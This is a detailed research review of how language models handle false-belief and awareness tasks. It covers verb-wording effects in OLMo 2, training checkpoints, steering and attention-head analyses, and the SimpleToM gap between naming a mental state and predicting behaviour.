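The 7B model reverses the ranking. With "goes to get" it chose the End location in 94 of 96 passages. It got every control right and nearly every false-belief story wrong, the same reality bias that three-year-olds show. With "thinks" it chose End less often, and discrimination rose from .042 to .250.

d′ can't confirm the reversal. The model never answered Start in the indirect controls, and z(0) is minus infinity. There are standard corrections for a count of zero, but one gives about 0.58 and another about 0.68, on either side of the roughly 0.65 that the model reached with "thinks". With so few Start answers, there is hardly any information about whether the model was keeping track of what the character saw.

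The 32B model's discrimination fell from .583 to .333, but its d′ stayed the same, so its stronger bias could explain the whole fall. The 1B model barely told the stories apart under either ending.

All four models gave more Start answers with "thinks", though for the 1B model the difference was only three passages out of 96. Which ending yields the better score seems to depend largely on the model's initial bias. "Thinks" hurts a model that was already near the middle of the range, but it helps one that otherwise always answers End, because it brings the answers back to the middle, where a difference between stories can show.

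These comparisons are based on small numbers. The 7B model's gain in discrimination is 10 passages out of 48 and the 13B model's loss is 15, and all the passages come from the same 12 stories. Comparing average log-odds would be more informative than comparing counts, because log-odds can change even when the answer stays the same. Anyone with access to the models could report, for each ending, how far the log-odds drop when the character watches the move and how much they vary between passages.

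### Do larger models show a larger effect?

The two studies from 2026 disagree about whether the verb's effect depends on model size. Trott and colleagues found that the verb's coefficient became more negative by about 2.04 with every tenfold increase in parameters. Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe the effect as equally strong across sizes. They estimated a change of −0.01 per billion parameters, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.00.

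The conflict comes partly from how model size is counted. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters is a large step in multiples of ten, which Trott and colleagues used, but a small one in billions. A change of −0.01 per billion may not be negligible, since it adds up to −0.7 over 70 billion parameters, and the lower end of the interval adds up to −2.1. Kouwenhoven and colleagues didn't find a reliable trend, but their data don't rule out a considerable one. Extreme coefficients like −11.67 could also have strongly influenced the slope that Trott and colleagues estimated.

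In the OLMo 2 family, the rate of Start answers rose by .03 for the 1B model, .42 for 7B, .55 for 13B and .27 for 32B. These figures are consistent with an effect that appears once a model is large enough to follow the story and then has no steady relation to size. If so, a sample with many very small models would show the effect growing with model size, and a sample with fewer of them might not. Four models can't establish this, but it would explain how both studies could be right about their own samples.

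Missing controls are also a bigger problem with larger models, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that larger models did better on false-belief stories and worse on controls. With "thinks", OLMo 2's accuracy on false-belief stories rose from .292 at 1B to .979 at 32B, while its accuracy on controls fell from .750 to .354. Discrimination with the indirect ending did improve with size, from .021 to .583, but by much less than the false-belief scores alone would suggest.

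### Current frontier models

No published study appears to have compared the two endings on current frontier models. The largest open-weight models in the studies above have about 70 billion parameters, and both they and GPT-3 are much less capable than the best systems of late 2026. Two other studies from 2026 come closest to making this comparison.

One of them, in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked OpenAI models how likely a character with a false belief was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 put about 100 percent on the container that matched the character's belief, while GPT-4o put 43 percent on it in one condition and about 77 percent in others. GPT-5's result shows that it doesn't have the reality bias of OLMo 2 7B. But the character's belief was always false, so a model that always named the old location would have got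 the same score as GPT-5. The study also didn't vary the verb.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) did include true beliefs. In a text-based game, 28 models had to decide whether a teammate needed to be told where an object was. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched people on the tasks about other players' beliefs. The most recent models therefore probably don't have a strong general bias towards "the old place". The study doesn't show how they would respond to "thinks", because they never had to write a sentence about the teammate's belief.

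Running the 192 passages on a current model would be inexpensive, but a model that gets nearly every passage right leaves almost no room for the verb to change its answers. Most companies also don't release the probabilities that would reveal a smaller shift. Ackerman found that scores dropped when a scenario contained more changes in what a character knew or believed. A harder version of Sean's story, in which Anna moves the book several times while Sean watches only some of the moves, might therefore lower a strong model's score enough that the two endings could produce different answers.

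## How the verb effect arises in training and inside the model

Counting answers shows how large the verb effect is but not where it comes from, so researchers have also studied checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and the numbers a model computes as it processes a passage. OLMo 2 suits both kinds of study because its developers published its checkpoints and training data.

### When the effect appears

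Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 50 checkpoints of each OLMo 2 model, spaced evenly by how much text the model had processed. They also searched the training data for the 192 passages, using two main checks. An index of crawled web pages contained seven links to the archive that holds the stories, but the saved pages did not include the stories. A word-for-word search of the data used for later training found no matches. These checks would miss a paraphrase or a copy posted elsewhere on the web, but they make it unlikely that the models had memorized the answers.

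The models learned grammar long before they could answer questions about false-belief stories. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. OLMo 2 passed 80 percent on it after about 25 billion tokens and stayed above that level. It did better than chance on the false-belief task only after about 12.5 percent of the training data, and its scores kept fluctuating afterwards.

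The published figures for this gap are inconsistent. Kouwenhoven and colleagues put the grammar milestone at 0.05 percent of the data and describe 12.5 percent as 25 times later, but it would be 250 times later. If 0.05 is a mistake for 0.5, that mismatch disappears. Their appendix gives at least 300 billion tokens for stable above-chance performance, which is at least 12 times later than 25 billion. Grammar comes much earlier by all of these figures.

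Accuracy on false-belief stories and accuracy on true-belief controls diverged during training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tracked this by counting an item as correct only if the model got it right with both endings. Small models ended up better at the controls, and large ones at the false-belief stories. The accuracies at the last checkpoint imply that the 7B model got both endings right on at most 4 percent of false-belief items and about 69 percent of controls. The 32B model did so on at least 81 percent of false-belief items and at most 35 percent of controls. This contrast largely reflects the two models' opposite response biases.

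Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of models trained on roughly a tenth as much text. The Pythia models performed at chance at every size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite its additional training text. Performing above chance seems to require both a large enough model and enough training text.

In the 13B model, the response to the verb appeared late in the first stage of training. Accuracy on controls with "thinks" suddenly dropped, while accuracy on false-belief stories with "goes to get" rose. Both changes shift answers towards the Start location, so the model may have acquired a general leaning towards Start as well as a response to the verb. The timing is also uncertain. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested every checkpoint of the 7B model and found considerable variation from one to the next, so part of a sudden change could be noise.

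The 13B model had generally become good at reporting where the object was at the start and end of the story before it improved on the false belief task, so its errors with "thinks" probably don't come from losing track of the object. It was much worse at keeping track of the characters. When asked who had first put the object down, it tended to name the character who moved it later. This confusion would make it hard for the model to work out which character is mistaken.

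The verb effect is present at the end of pre-training, so a model can acquire it just by learning to predict text. This fits both explanations considered earlier.

### What later training changes

After pre-training, OLMo 2 was trained first to imitate good replies (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse replies (direct preference optimization), and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check. There was some reason to expect this to help the model attribute beliefs, since a useful reply often depends on working out what the other person has in mind.

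Across 17 models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction tuning weakened the crossover between the two endings and reasoning training strengthened it. The numbers are clearest for false-belief stories. Assuming their regression was set up in the usual way, changing "thinks" to "goes to get" divided the odds of a right answer by about 3 in base models, 2.1 in instruction-tuned models and 9 in reasoning models. The differences between model types are uncertain. With the base-model figure held fixed, the credible intervals run from 1.5 to 3 for instruction-tuned models and from about 4 to 21 for reasoning models.

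The reasoning models came from only two families, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, and none of them could write out its steps before answering. These results therefore don't show that reasoning models are worse at this in practice.

Instruction tuning seems to help mainly with the indirect ending. Rivière and colleagues found that OLMo 2 13B improved markedly on false-belief stories with "goes to get", while its accuracy with "thinks" hardly changed at any stage. Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw little change in this model's true-belief controls, so it probably got better at telling false-belief stories from true-belief ones and did not just make another shift towards Start. After the same training, the 32B model did worse on the controls, and the 1B model did worse on controls with "goes to get".

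### Steering a model with a "think" vector

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The model predicts the next word from the activations at the last token. Researchers can test whether a pattern in the activations affects the output by changing these numbers while the model runs and seeing whether the answer changes.

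Steering is a simple way of doing this:

1. Run the model on a passage that ends with "thinks" and on the same passage ending with "goes to get", and record the activations at the last token of each.
2. Subtract the "goes to get" activations from the "thinks" activations, and average the differences over many pairs. Whatever varies from story to story tends to cancel out, leaving what the pairs have in common.
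3. Run the model on a new passage and add the resulting vector to its activations, or subtract it.

The model continues with *h* + *v* or *h* − *v* in place of *h*, where *h* is the activations and *v* is the vector. The method works for many kinds of behaviour. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), adding such vectors made reasoning models backtrack more often in their written steps, and subtracting them made the models backtrack less often.

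Kouwenhoven and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B Instruct because its answers differed starkly between the two endings. They tried layers 8 to 16 and found the strongest effects at layers 10 to 12. For each scenario, they built the vector from the other 11, so the vector used on Sean's story contained nothing about his book or the box.

If the vector carries the effect of "thinks", adding it should move answers towards Start and subtracting it should move them towards End. The results at layers 10 to 12 were:

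| Passage | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | accuracy rises (towards Start) | accuracy falls (towards End) |
| False belief, "thinks" | accuracy falls (towards End) | accuracy falls (towards End) |
| True belief, "goes to get" | accuracy falls (towards Start) | accuracy rises (towards End) |
| True belief, "thinks" | little change | accuracy rises (towards End) |

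Six of the eight results go the expected way. The two that don't both come from adding the vector to a passage that already contains "thinks". In false-belief stories, accuracy was already near its maximum, which explains why the vector didn't raise it but not why it lowered it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that adding the same information twice is redundant and may disrupt the model. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. It also doesn't explain why adding the vector to passages with "thinks" had so little effect in the controls, where answers should have had more room to move towards Start.

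### What the vector contains

The method cannot show that the "think vector" represents only the mental verb, because the vector contains everything that consistently differs between the two endings. In the scenario about Ed's keys, the endings are "Ed thinks the keys are in the ..." and "Ed goes to get the keys from the ...". The first describes a state and uses "in", while the second describes an action and uses "from". The vector also includes any hint from "get" that the keys are really in the place named.

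The preposition "from" could matter because models readily continue a phrase the way it continued earlier in the text. In Ed's story, Seana moved the keys "from the hall", so a model that copied this phrase would complete "from the ..." with "hall", the Start location. Copying would therefore add Start answers, whereas "goes to get" reduces them, so copying can't cause the verb effect. It could still partly hide the effect in stories with this wording.

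Leaving each scenario out of its own vector doesn't help with this problem, because all 12 scenarios share a plot and the same two endings. The vector's ability to make a passage with one ending behave more like a passage with the other also isn't very surprising, since the difference between their activations has to include whatever produces the different answers. The experiment does show that a single direction, shared across stories, carries much of the influence. A vector computed from "thinks" and "knows", or from "thinks the keys are in the" and "looks for the keys in the", would come closer to isolating the mental verb. Computing it from sentences on an unrelated topic, such as when shops close, would show whether it depends on the Sally-Anne plot.

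Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared steered answers only with unsteered ones and reported no control vectors. The usual control is a random vector of the same length, which shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the answers. Adding and subtracting their vector had opposite effects on passages with "goes to get", so it did more than damage the model. But a random vector can also favour one of two answers by chance.

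Such accidental effects can be large. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) ran several controls in a different steering experiment. When they added the difference between a model's activations in false-belief and true-belief stories to its activations in true-belief stories, accuracy fell from 92.9 to 64.4 percent. Adding a random direction instead reduced accuracy to 85.8 percent. Adding a direction computed after shuffling the labels "false" and "true", which should contain nothing systematic about belief, reduced it to 78.2 percent, a drop about half as large as the original. In false-belief stories, subtracting the real direction reduced accuracy less than subtracting the shuffled one. Until someone runs similar controls for the think vector, it isn't clear how much of its effect is specific to "thinks".

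### How models keep belief apart from reality

Steering doesn't show what the later layers do with the information in the vector. Three studies have examined how models separate what a character believes from what is true: *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), and a study by Sahin and colleagues. None tested both prompt formats.

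| Study | Models | Intervention | Main number | Prompt format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, all instruction-tuned | Copy activations from one story into another | Answer changed as predicted in 80 of 80 cases | Direct only |
| Steele and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B | Swap a small part of the activations | Answer switched between belief and reality in 100% of cases | Direct only |
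| Sahin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with some tests on Gemma-2-27B-it | Copy or shift the outputs of individual attention heads | Directions from photograph and code tasks shifted belief answers by 111% and 75% as much as one from belief stories | Indirect only |

**Lookbacks.** In a typical story from Prakash and colleagues, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must answer what one of them believes a container holds. The model appears to label each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second. To answer, it uses the labels of the character and container to find the label of the right drink, then looks back for the word itself.

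The evidence comes from copying activations at the last token from another story, in which the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied them from the middle layers of the 70B model, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". Beer was the first drink in the story the model was answering about, but the wrong answer to both stories, so the copied activations must have contained something like "the first drink". After layer 56 the same procedure produced "tea", so by then the activations contained the word. When a story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates a further label, which lets it include her actions in what Bob believes.

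This mechanism may not be the one at work in models with a known verb effect. Prakash and colleagues always asked what a character "believes", and their prompt spelled out the rules for forming beliefs. In the main stories, a character who saw nothing had no belief, so the right answer was "unknown" and no character held a false belief. A smaller check on an existing benchmark did include false beliefs, but it also used only belief questions. They didn't study the activations of OLMo 2 13B Instruct because it was right on only 52 percent of the main task when the characters couldn't see each other and 36 percent when the story specified who could see whom.

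Steele and colleagues used shorter texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that the models represent the two colours in much the same way. A small set of directions that controlled the answer about Anna's belief also controlled the answer about reality, 87 to 95 percent as strongly. The distinction between belief and reality appeared at the end of the prompt, in another set of directions that the researchers call a router. Copying the router from a text about a different object switched the model's answer between the real and believed colours, without bringing over the other object's colour. Removing the router from OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero.

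Steele and colleagues tested other verbs in only one model. There, a router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't depend on a single word. But all three phrases name a mental state, and the researchers note that they didn't test predictions of action.

Switching the router to the character's belief can explain at most part of the verb effect. If "thinks" makes that switch and "goes to get" leaves the router closer to reality, that could explain why "thinks" raises accuracy in false-belief stories. It can't explain the errors in true-belief controls, where the basket is the right answer according to both Sean's belief and reality. Something must also make the model answer as though belief and reality differ.

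**Detecting a mismatch.** Sahin and colleagues found a signal that could play this role by studying attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one group of heads around layers 29 to 35 responded to whether a character's belief was out of date. Another group, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. The researchers also measured the effect of copying each head between paired stories. When the stories differed both in whether the belief was outdated and in the answer, each head's effect closely matched the sum of its effects in pairs that differed in only one of these ways (r = 0.98).

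The heads that detect outdated beliefs also responded to a photograph taken before an object moved and to a list copied in a computer program before the original changed. Relative to random directions of the same length, the direction taken from photograph tasks changed answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits (the units in which a model scores possible next words), the one from belief stories by 20.9, and the one from code by 15.6. In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated location always came first, so the heads might have tracked order. The code tasks varied position separately, and the heads still responded to whether the copy was out of date.

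If "thinks" strengthens this mismatch signal, it should push answers towards Start whether or not the character saw the move, as happens with the 192 passages. This would also fit the linguistic explanation, since "thinks" hints that belief and reality differ. But it remains a guess, because Sahin and colleagues' belief questions were about behaviour or speech, such as "Where would Alice go to find the truck?", and contained no mental verb.

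Researchers could test this guess by running the true-belief controls with both endings and checking whether the mismatch signal is stronger after "thinks". They could then subtract the direction taken from photograph tasks and check whether the extra Start answers disappear. That direction comes from texts without "thinks", "goes to get" or a mistaken character, so it would avoid most of the ambiguity of the think vector.

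## Naming a mental state versus predicting behaviour

Predicting behaviour takes more reasoning in some tests than it does in Sean's story. In these tests, a model must say whether a character is aware of some fact, and then predict what the character will do. Many models do almost perfectly on awareness but badly on behaviour. Researchers often take this to mean that models can identify what people believe but don't use this when predicting behaviour, though the evidence supports only part of that interpretation.

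### From a can of Pringles to the cashier

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, use stories of two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and takes it to the cashier. Predicting whether she will pay or report the mould takes four inferences:

1. Mary can't see into the can, so she hasn't noticed the mould.
2. She therefore believes that the chips are fine.
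3. She wants chips that she can eat.
4. So she will pay for them.

A model needs little more than step 1 to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, but it needs all four steps to predict what she does. Even a model that understood beliefs well might therefore score lower on behaviour, because it has more chances to go wrong.

BigToM, an earlier benchmark published by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues in 2023, paired questions about belief with questions about action. Its stories come in versions where the character does or doesn't witness some change. The text makes this explicit with phrases like "sees" or "does not notice", and Gu and colleagues object that a model can match such phrases to an answer without inferring anything. They also find some of the stories unrealistic, such as one in which Cheng fails to notice a power outage while using a projector to show a documentary.

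The *SimpleToM* stories were meant to avoid words of this kind, so the model being tested has to infer what the character could have perceived. They cover ten everyday situations in which people lack information, including groceries, second-hand goods, opaque bags and locked devices. Four language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 in which none of three trained annotators rejected anything. The annotators checked that the character was unlikely to notice the hidden fact, and that one of the two possible actions made sense only for someone unaware of it and the other only for someone aware. Knowing whether the character is aware of the fact is therefore nearly enough to predict what they will do.

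Each story has three questions, 3,441 in all:

- **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to be aware that the can has mouldy chips in it?
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- **Judgment:** Mary paid. Was that reasonable?

The awareness question is a direct prompt, but "aware" is factive, like "know", so the question doesn't hint at a false belief the way "thinks" does. If models do better on this question, the reason must be something other than that hint.

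### The scores

Gu and colleagues tested 21 models. Every question has two options, so guessing would score 50 percent. These are ten of the results, in percent correct, with margins of error of at most 2.9 points:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
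| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The last four models, which are reasoning models, do better on average but not consistently. OpenAI's o1 scored well below its preview version, and increasing its reasoning effort raised its behaviour score by only 1.4 points. Gu and colleagues summarise the pattern as "Knowing ≠ Applying" in slides for a 2026 machine-learning conference.

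Gu and colleagues collected human answers to the three questions for 50 of the stories. People's accuracy stayed high on all three and dropped much less than the models' did. The comparison is rough, because with 50 questions of each type, a score near 90 percent would have a margin of about eight points either way. The high human scores on awareness and behaviour are also partly due to screening, because the annotators had already removed stories where people might disagree. They hadn't screened the judgment questions, so the human result there is more informative.

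### Worse than guessing

The extra steps between belief and action can't fully explain these scores, because random errors in those steps would only pull accuracy towards 50 percent. GPT-3.5 scored 7.6 percent on behaviour, and GPT-4o scored 15.3 percent on judgment. To score that low, a model has to show a reality bias, favouring the answer that would be right if Mary knew about the mould.

Smaller models did better on judgment than some much larger ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6 percent, while the 405-billion-parameter version scored 10.0 percent. The small model was probably guessing. A model can only be consistently wrong if it connects buying the chips with the mould and infers that paying would be foolish for someone who knew about the mould.

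In one example of the mistake, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. When asked to think step by step about what the neighbour will do, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would put safety first by keeping away and calling animal control. It did not explain how the neighbour could know about the snake. The model may have been predicting how a story would continue rather than how a person would behave, since a hidden snake introduced at the start of a story usually comes up again later.

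The wording of the judgment question may add to the problem. The full prompt states that Mary paid "and not" that she reported the mould. Mentioning the report makes it sound like an option she passed over, which it could be only if she knew about the mould. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three strong models, never got above 30 percent, and concluded that wording wasn't the cause. But the alternative questions they list all keep this contrast, and three of the four describe the character as having "chosen" one action over the other. These variants therefore don't show how models would answer if the prompt left the report out. People coped with the contrast, so models would still differ from people, but the difference might be in how they read the question.

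### Does a correct "no" show that the model knows?

The claim that models "know" what characters are aware of rests on awareness scores above 95 percent. But the character is unaware in every *SimpleToM* story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100 percent. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models in the study, scored 91.8 percent, while the three-billion-parameter version scored 62.1. The smaller model's higher score more likely reflects a bias towards "no" than a better understanding of awareness.

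Some models predict behaviour better than they name the mental state behind it. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 297 of the stories. Five were "typed decision models", which give each option in a list a probability and choose one instead of writing a reply. Two of these, Tiny-Jev and OpenJev-0.6B, answered only 1.7 and 3.7 percent of the awareness questions correctly. Yet OpenJev-0.6B scored 83.5 percent on the behaviour and judgment questions combined, the highest of all 12 models. These scores probably don't measure understanding, because OpenJev-0.6B would then be applying knowledge that it almost never has.

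Gu and colleagues use only unaware characters and defend this with the usual argument for false-belief tests, but such tests still need true-belief controls. Suppose a model answers "not aware" in 96 percent of these stories and in 90 percent of versions where Mary has found out about the mould. Suppose it also predicts that she will pay in 50 percent of the original stories and 5 percent of the altered ones. On the published questions it would score 96 percent on awareness and 50 percent on behaviour, much like GPT-4o. Yet its answers would differ between the two versions by 6 points on awareness and 45 on behaviour, so the behaviour question would be the one showing that its answers depend on what Mary knows.

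Such controls would be easy to make. A shop assistant could tell Mary about the mould before she reaches the cashier, and all three correct answers would flip. The annotators have already approved the action she would take if she knew. When they reused the stories, neither Chung and colleagues nor Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (discussed below) added versions in which the character knows.

The nearest substitute is a comparison across benchmarks. In a separate experiment, Chung and colleagues gave the typed models 200 pairs of questions from *SimpleToM* and 200 from BigToM, where true and false beliefs are equally common. The strongest of them, Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe, did this:

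| | Awareness or belief | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| *SimpleToM* (character always unaware) | 91.0 | 65.0 |
| BigToM (half true beliefs, half false) | 84.5 | 92.0 |

On BigToM the gap was reversed, and Jev was better at predicting what characters would do than at naming what they believed. The missing controls may not be the reason, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways, most importantly that BigToM's stories state what the character perceived. Still, the table shows that the gap isn't a fixed property of the model.

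GPT-5 and Claude don't necessarily answer "no" regardless of the story. Strong models can probably tell who knows what, since the most recent ones matched people in Ackerman's game, which included true beliefs. *SimpleToM* can't show this ability, so a score of 98 percent shouldn't count as a measure of it.

### Reminding a model of its own answer

If a model has the right belief to hand and doesn't use it, putting that belief in front of it should help. Gu and colleagues tested this with a mental-state reminder. They asked the awareness question, then repeated it in the next prompt, together with the model's own answer, before asking about behaviour or judgment. They also tried instructions that contained no answer. One was a generic request to think step by step. Another added a sentence telling the model to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of. The cells give percent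 correct on behaviour, then judgment:

| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Step by step, with attention to awareness | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder of its own awareness answer | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
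| Reminder and attention to awareness | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

The reminder raised Claude's behaviour score by almost 30 points, to within a point of its awareness score. Generic step-by-step reasoning had a much smaller effect, and no effect for Llama. GPT-4o's answer about the snake suggests that this is because a model can reason at length and still start by assuming that everybody knows what the reader knows.

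The instruction to attend to awareness doesn't give the model the answer, yet GPT-4o scored slightly higher on behaviour with it than with the reminder, and twice as high on judgment. So these models can often get from the story to the right prediction when told that awareness matters. Gu and colleagues reasonably treat the need for such specific help as a sign of fragility. It is also some evidence that the models have trouble noticing that the question is about someone's limited knowledge, rather than with the reasoning that follows.

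The missing controls affect this table as well. An instruction to consider what people are "not aware of" might lead a model to treat characters as ignorant by default, which is always correct in these stories. The same instruction could make a model worse at predicting what Mary does after the shop assistant has warned her.

The results on judgment questions fit the "know but don't apply" reading less well. With the reminder, the prompt states that Mary is unaware, yet GPT-4o and Llama still called her behaviour unreasonable more often than not. In another story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker invites him to a volleyball tournament and expects him to accept eagerly. When Claude was prompted to attend to awareness, its response noted that the coworker might not know about the bite, but still called expecting enthusiasm unreasonable "regardless of awareness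 of the specific issue". *SimpleToM* marks this strict view of how to treat coworkers as wrong, but the mistake, if it is one, isn't about what the coworker knows.

### Is it the question or the answer that helps?

A reminder contains both a question about awareness and an answer to it. Chung and colleagues separated the two. They had the typed models predict behaviour under four conditions: with nothing added, with the awareness or belief question but no answer, with the question and the model's own answer, and with the question and the opposite answer. Jev's scores, in percent correct, were:

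| Added to the prompt | *SimpleToM* | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0 | 92.0 |
| The question only | 80.5 | 98.0 |
| The question and Jev's own answer | 88.5 | 97.5 |
| The question and the opposite answer | 75.5 | 97.0 |

On *SimpleToM*, most of the reminder's benefit came from raising the subject. The question alone produced 15.5 of the 23.5 points that the full reminder gained. Jev scored higher even when the reminder contained the opposite answer than with no reminder, although that answer was false in 91 percent of the stories. The content of the answer still mattered, since Jev scored 13 points higher with its own answer than with the opposite one.

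Chung and colleagues then checked whether the supplied answer had to be about the particular story by making it "no" every time. Jev chose the same option in all 200 stories as it had when given its own answers, including the roughly 18 where its own answer had been "yes". For this purpose, a fixed "no" worked as well as a real prediction.

The results on BigToM are some evidence that a cue does more than make the model assume ignorance. Half of BigToM's characters have true beliefs, so a general bias towards "mistaken" would have lowered Jev's score on that half. Instead, Jev's errors fell from 16 in 200 to 4. Mentioning the belief seems to have made Jev better at using it, at least on this test. The word "thinks" made OLMo 2 13B worse at telling the two kinds of story apart. But that verb was part of the sentence the model had to complete, whereas an unanswered question about belief only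 directs attention.

Jev's gains may not carry over to other models. The other four typed models gained little or got worse, and OpenJev-0.6B fell from 69.5 to 59.0 percent on *SimpleToM* when it saw the question. Open-Jev-2B got 124 right when given its own answers, most of which were wrong, but only 113 when always given the correct answer, "no", so it does not appear to have used the answers sensibly. Gu and colleagues had no question-only condition, so it is unknown how much of Claude's 30-point gain came from the answer.

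### The gap on other benchmarks

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, turned the pattern into a number:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

Explicit questions ask the model to identify a mental state, and applied questions ask it to use one. The paper considers two rival hypotheses for a positive gap. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction (missing capacity), or it may have that reasoning but fail to use it under ordinary prompting (latent competence).

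Saxena and colleagues measured the gap for three open-weight models on three benchmarks. The entries are percentage points:

| Benchmark | Explicit question | Applied question | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SimpleToM* | Is Mary aware of the mould? | What will she do? Was it reasonable? | 21.0 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| OpenToM | What is Amir's attitude to Diego moving the scarf? | From Amir's perspective, how has the basket's fullness changed? | 8.5 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
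| DynToM | What does Henry believe in scene 1? | How does his belief change over five scenes? | −7.3 | 13.7 | 4.9 |

The "applied" questions in the other two benchmarks ask the model to name a mental state, not to predict what anyone will do. The question about the basket asks for Amir's belief, and the question about Henry asks for a series of beliefs. Both are harder than their "explicit" partners, but a small gap on them is weak evidence about predicting behaviour, so it doesn't show that the gap in *SimpleToM* is peculiar to that benchmark.

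A gap near zero can also mean that a model does badly on both kinds of question, as Saxena and colleagues point out. GPT-oss-20B answered 16.6 percent of DynToM's explicit questions and 11.7 percent of the applied ones correctly, while guessing would score about 14 percent. On OpenToM, none of the three models reached 50 percent on either kind. Subtracting one accuracy from another is also risky because the number of options varies. The attitude question about the scarf has three options and the basket question has six, so guessing scores 33 percent on the first and 17 percent on the second.

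On *SimpleToM*, the gap for behaviour alone is about 33 points for Qwen, 71 for Llama and 30 for GPT-oss. Most of GPT-oss's larger pooled gap comes from judgment, where it was right 3.1 percent of the time. It scored 100.0 percent on awareness under all six methods for which the paper breaks down its results. That may be mastery, but a model that always answered "no" would get the same score.

To decide between the hypotheses, Saxena and colleagues tried several kinds of help. A reminder raised Llama's behaviour score from 28.9 to 63.2 percent. Before each test question, they also briefly trained a small set of added weights on an answered question from the same family of stories, then reset those weights afterwards. Llama scored 37.1 percent with this training alone and 69.7 percent with both the training and the reminder. Showing the model the answered question without training gave 66.0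 percent.

These gains are weaker evidence for latent competence than they seem. The correct behaviour in *SimpleToM* is always that of someone unaware, so a model can learn which sort of option to pick from one worked example. If the example had taught Llama to reason from what characters know, its judgments should have improved too, but their accuracy fell from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary prompting understates what the models can achieve, but they don't conclude that the models already had the knowledge, and they leave the missing-capacity hypothesis open.

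### One model, three sets of scores

Llama-3.1-8B appears in all three studies of the *SimpleToM* stories, with very different results:

| Study | How the model answered | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment | Behaviour and judgment pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Wrote "(A)" or "(B)" | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 | 46.6 |
| Chung and colleagues (297 stories) | Wrote a letter | 82.5 | n/a | n/a | 56.7 |
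| Saxena and colleagues | Probability of each option's words | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 | 27.5 |

The gap is 42, 26 or 72 points by Saxena and colleagues' formula, depending on the study. The main difference is probably how the studies read the model's answer. Gu and colleagues asked the model to answer with a letter. Saxena and colleagues added up the log probabilities of the tokens in each option, such as "Reasonable" and "Not reasonable", and took the option with the higher total, so the model didn't have to write anything.

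Answering with a letter adds a step because the model must match its answer to a label, and small models often favour one label regardless of what it stands for. If (A) and (B) are correct equally often, this bias pulls every score towards 50 percent. The letter-based scores are all closer to 50 than those based on the options' words. But this bias can't raise a score from 26 to above 50, so something else must have affected the answers.

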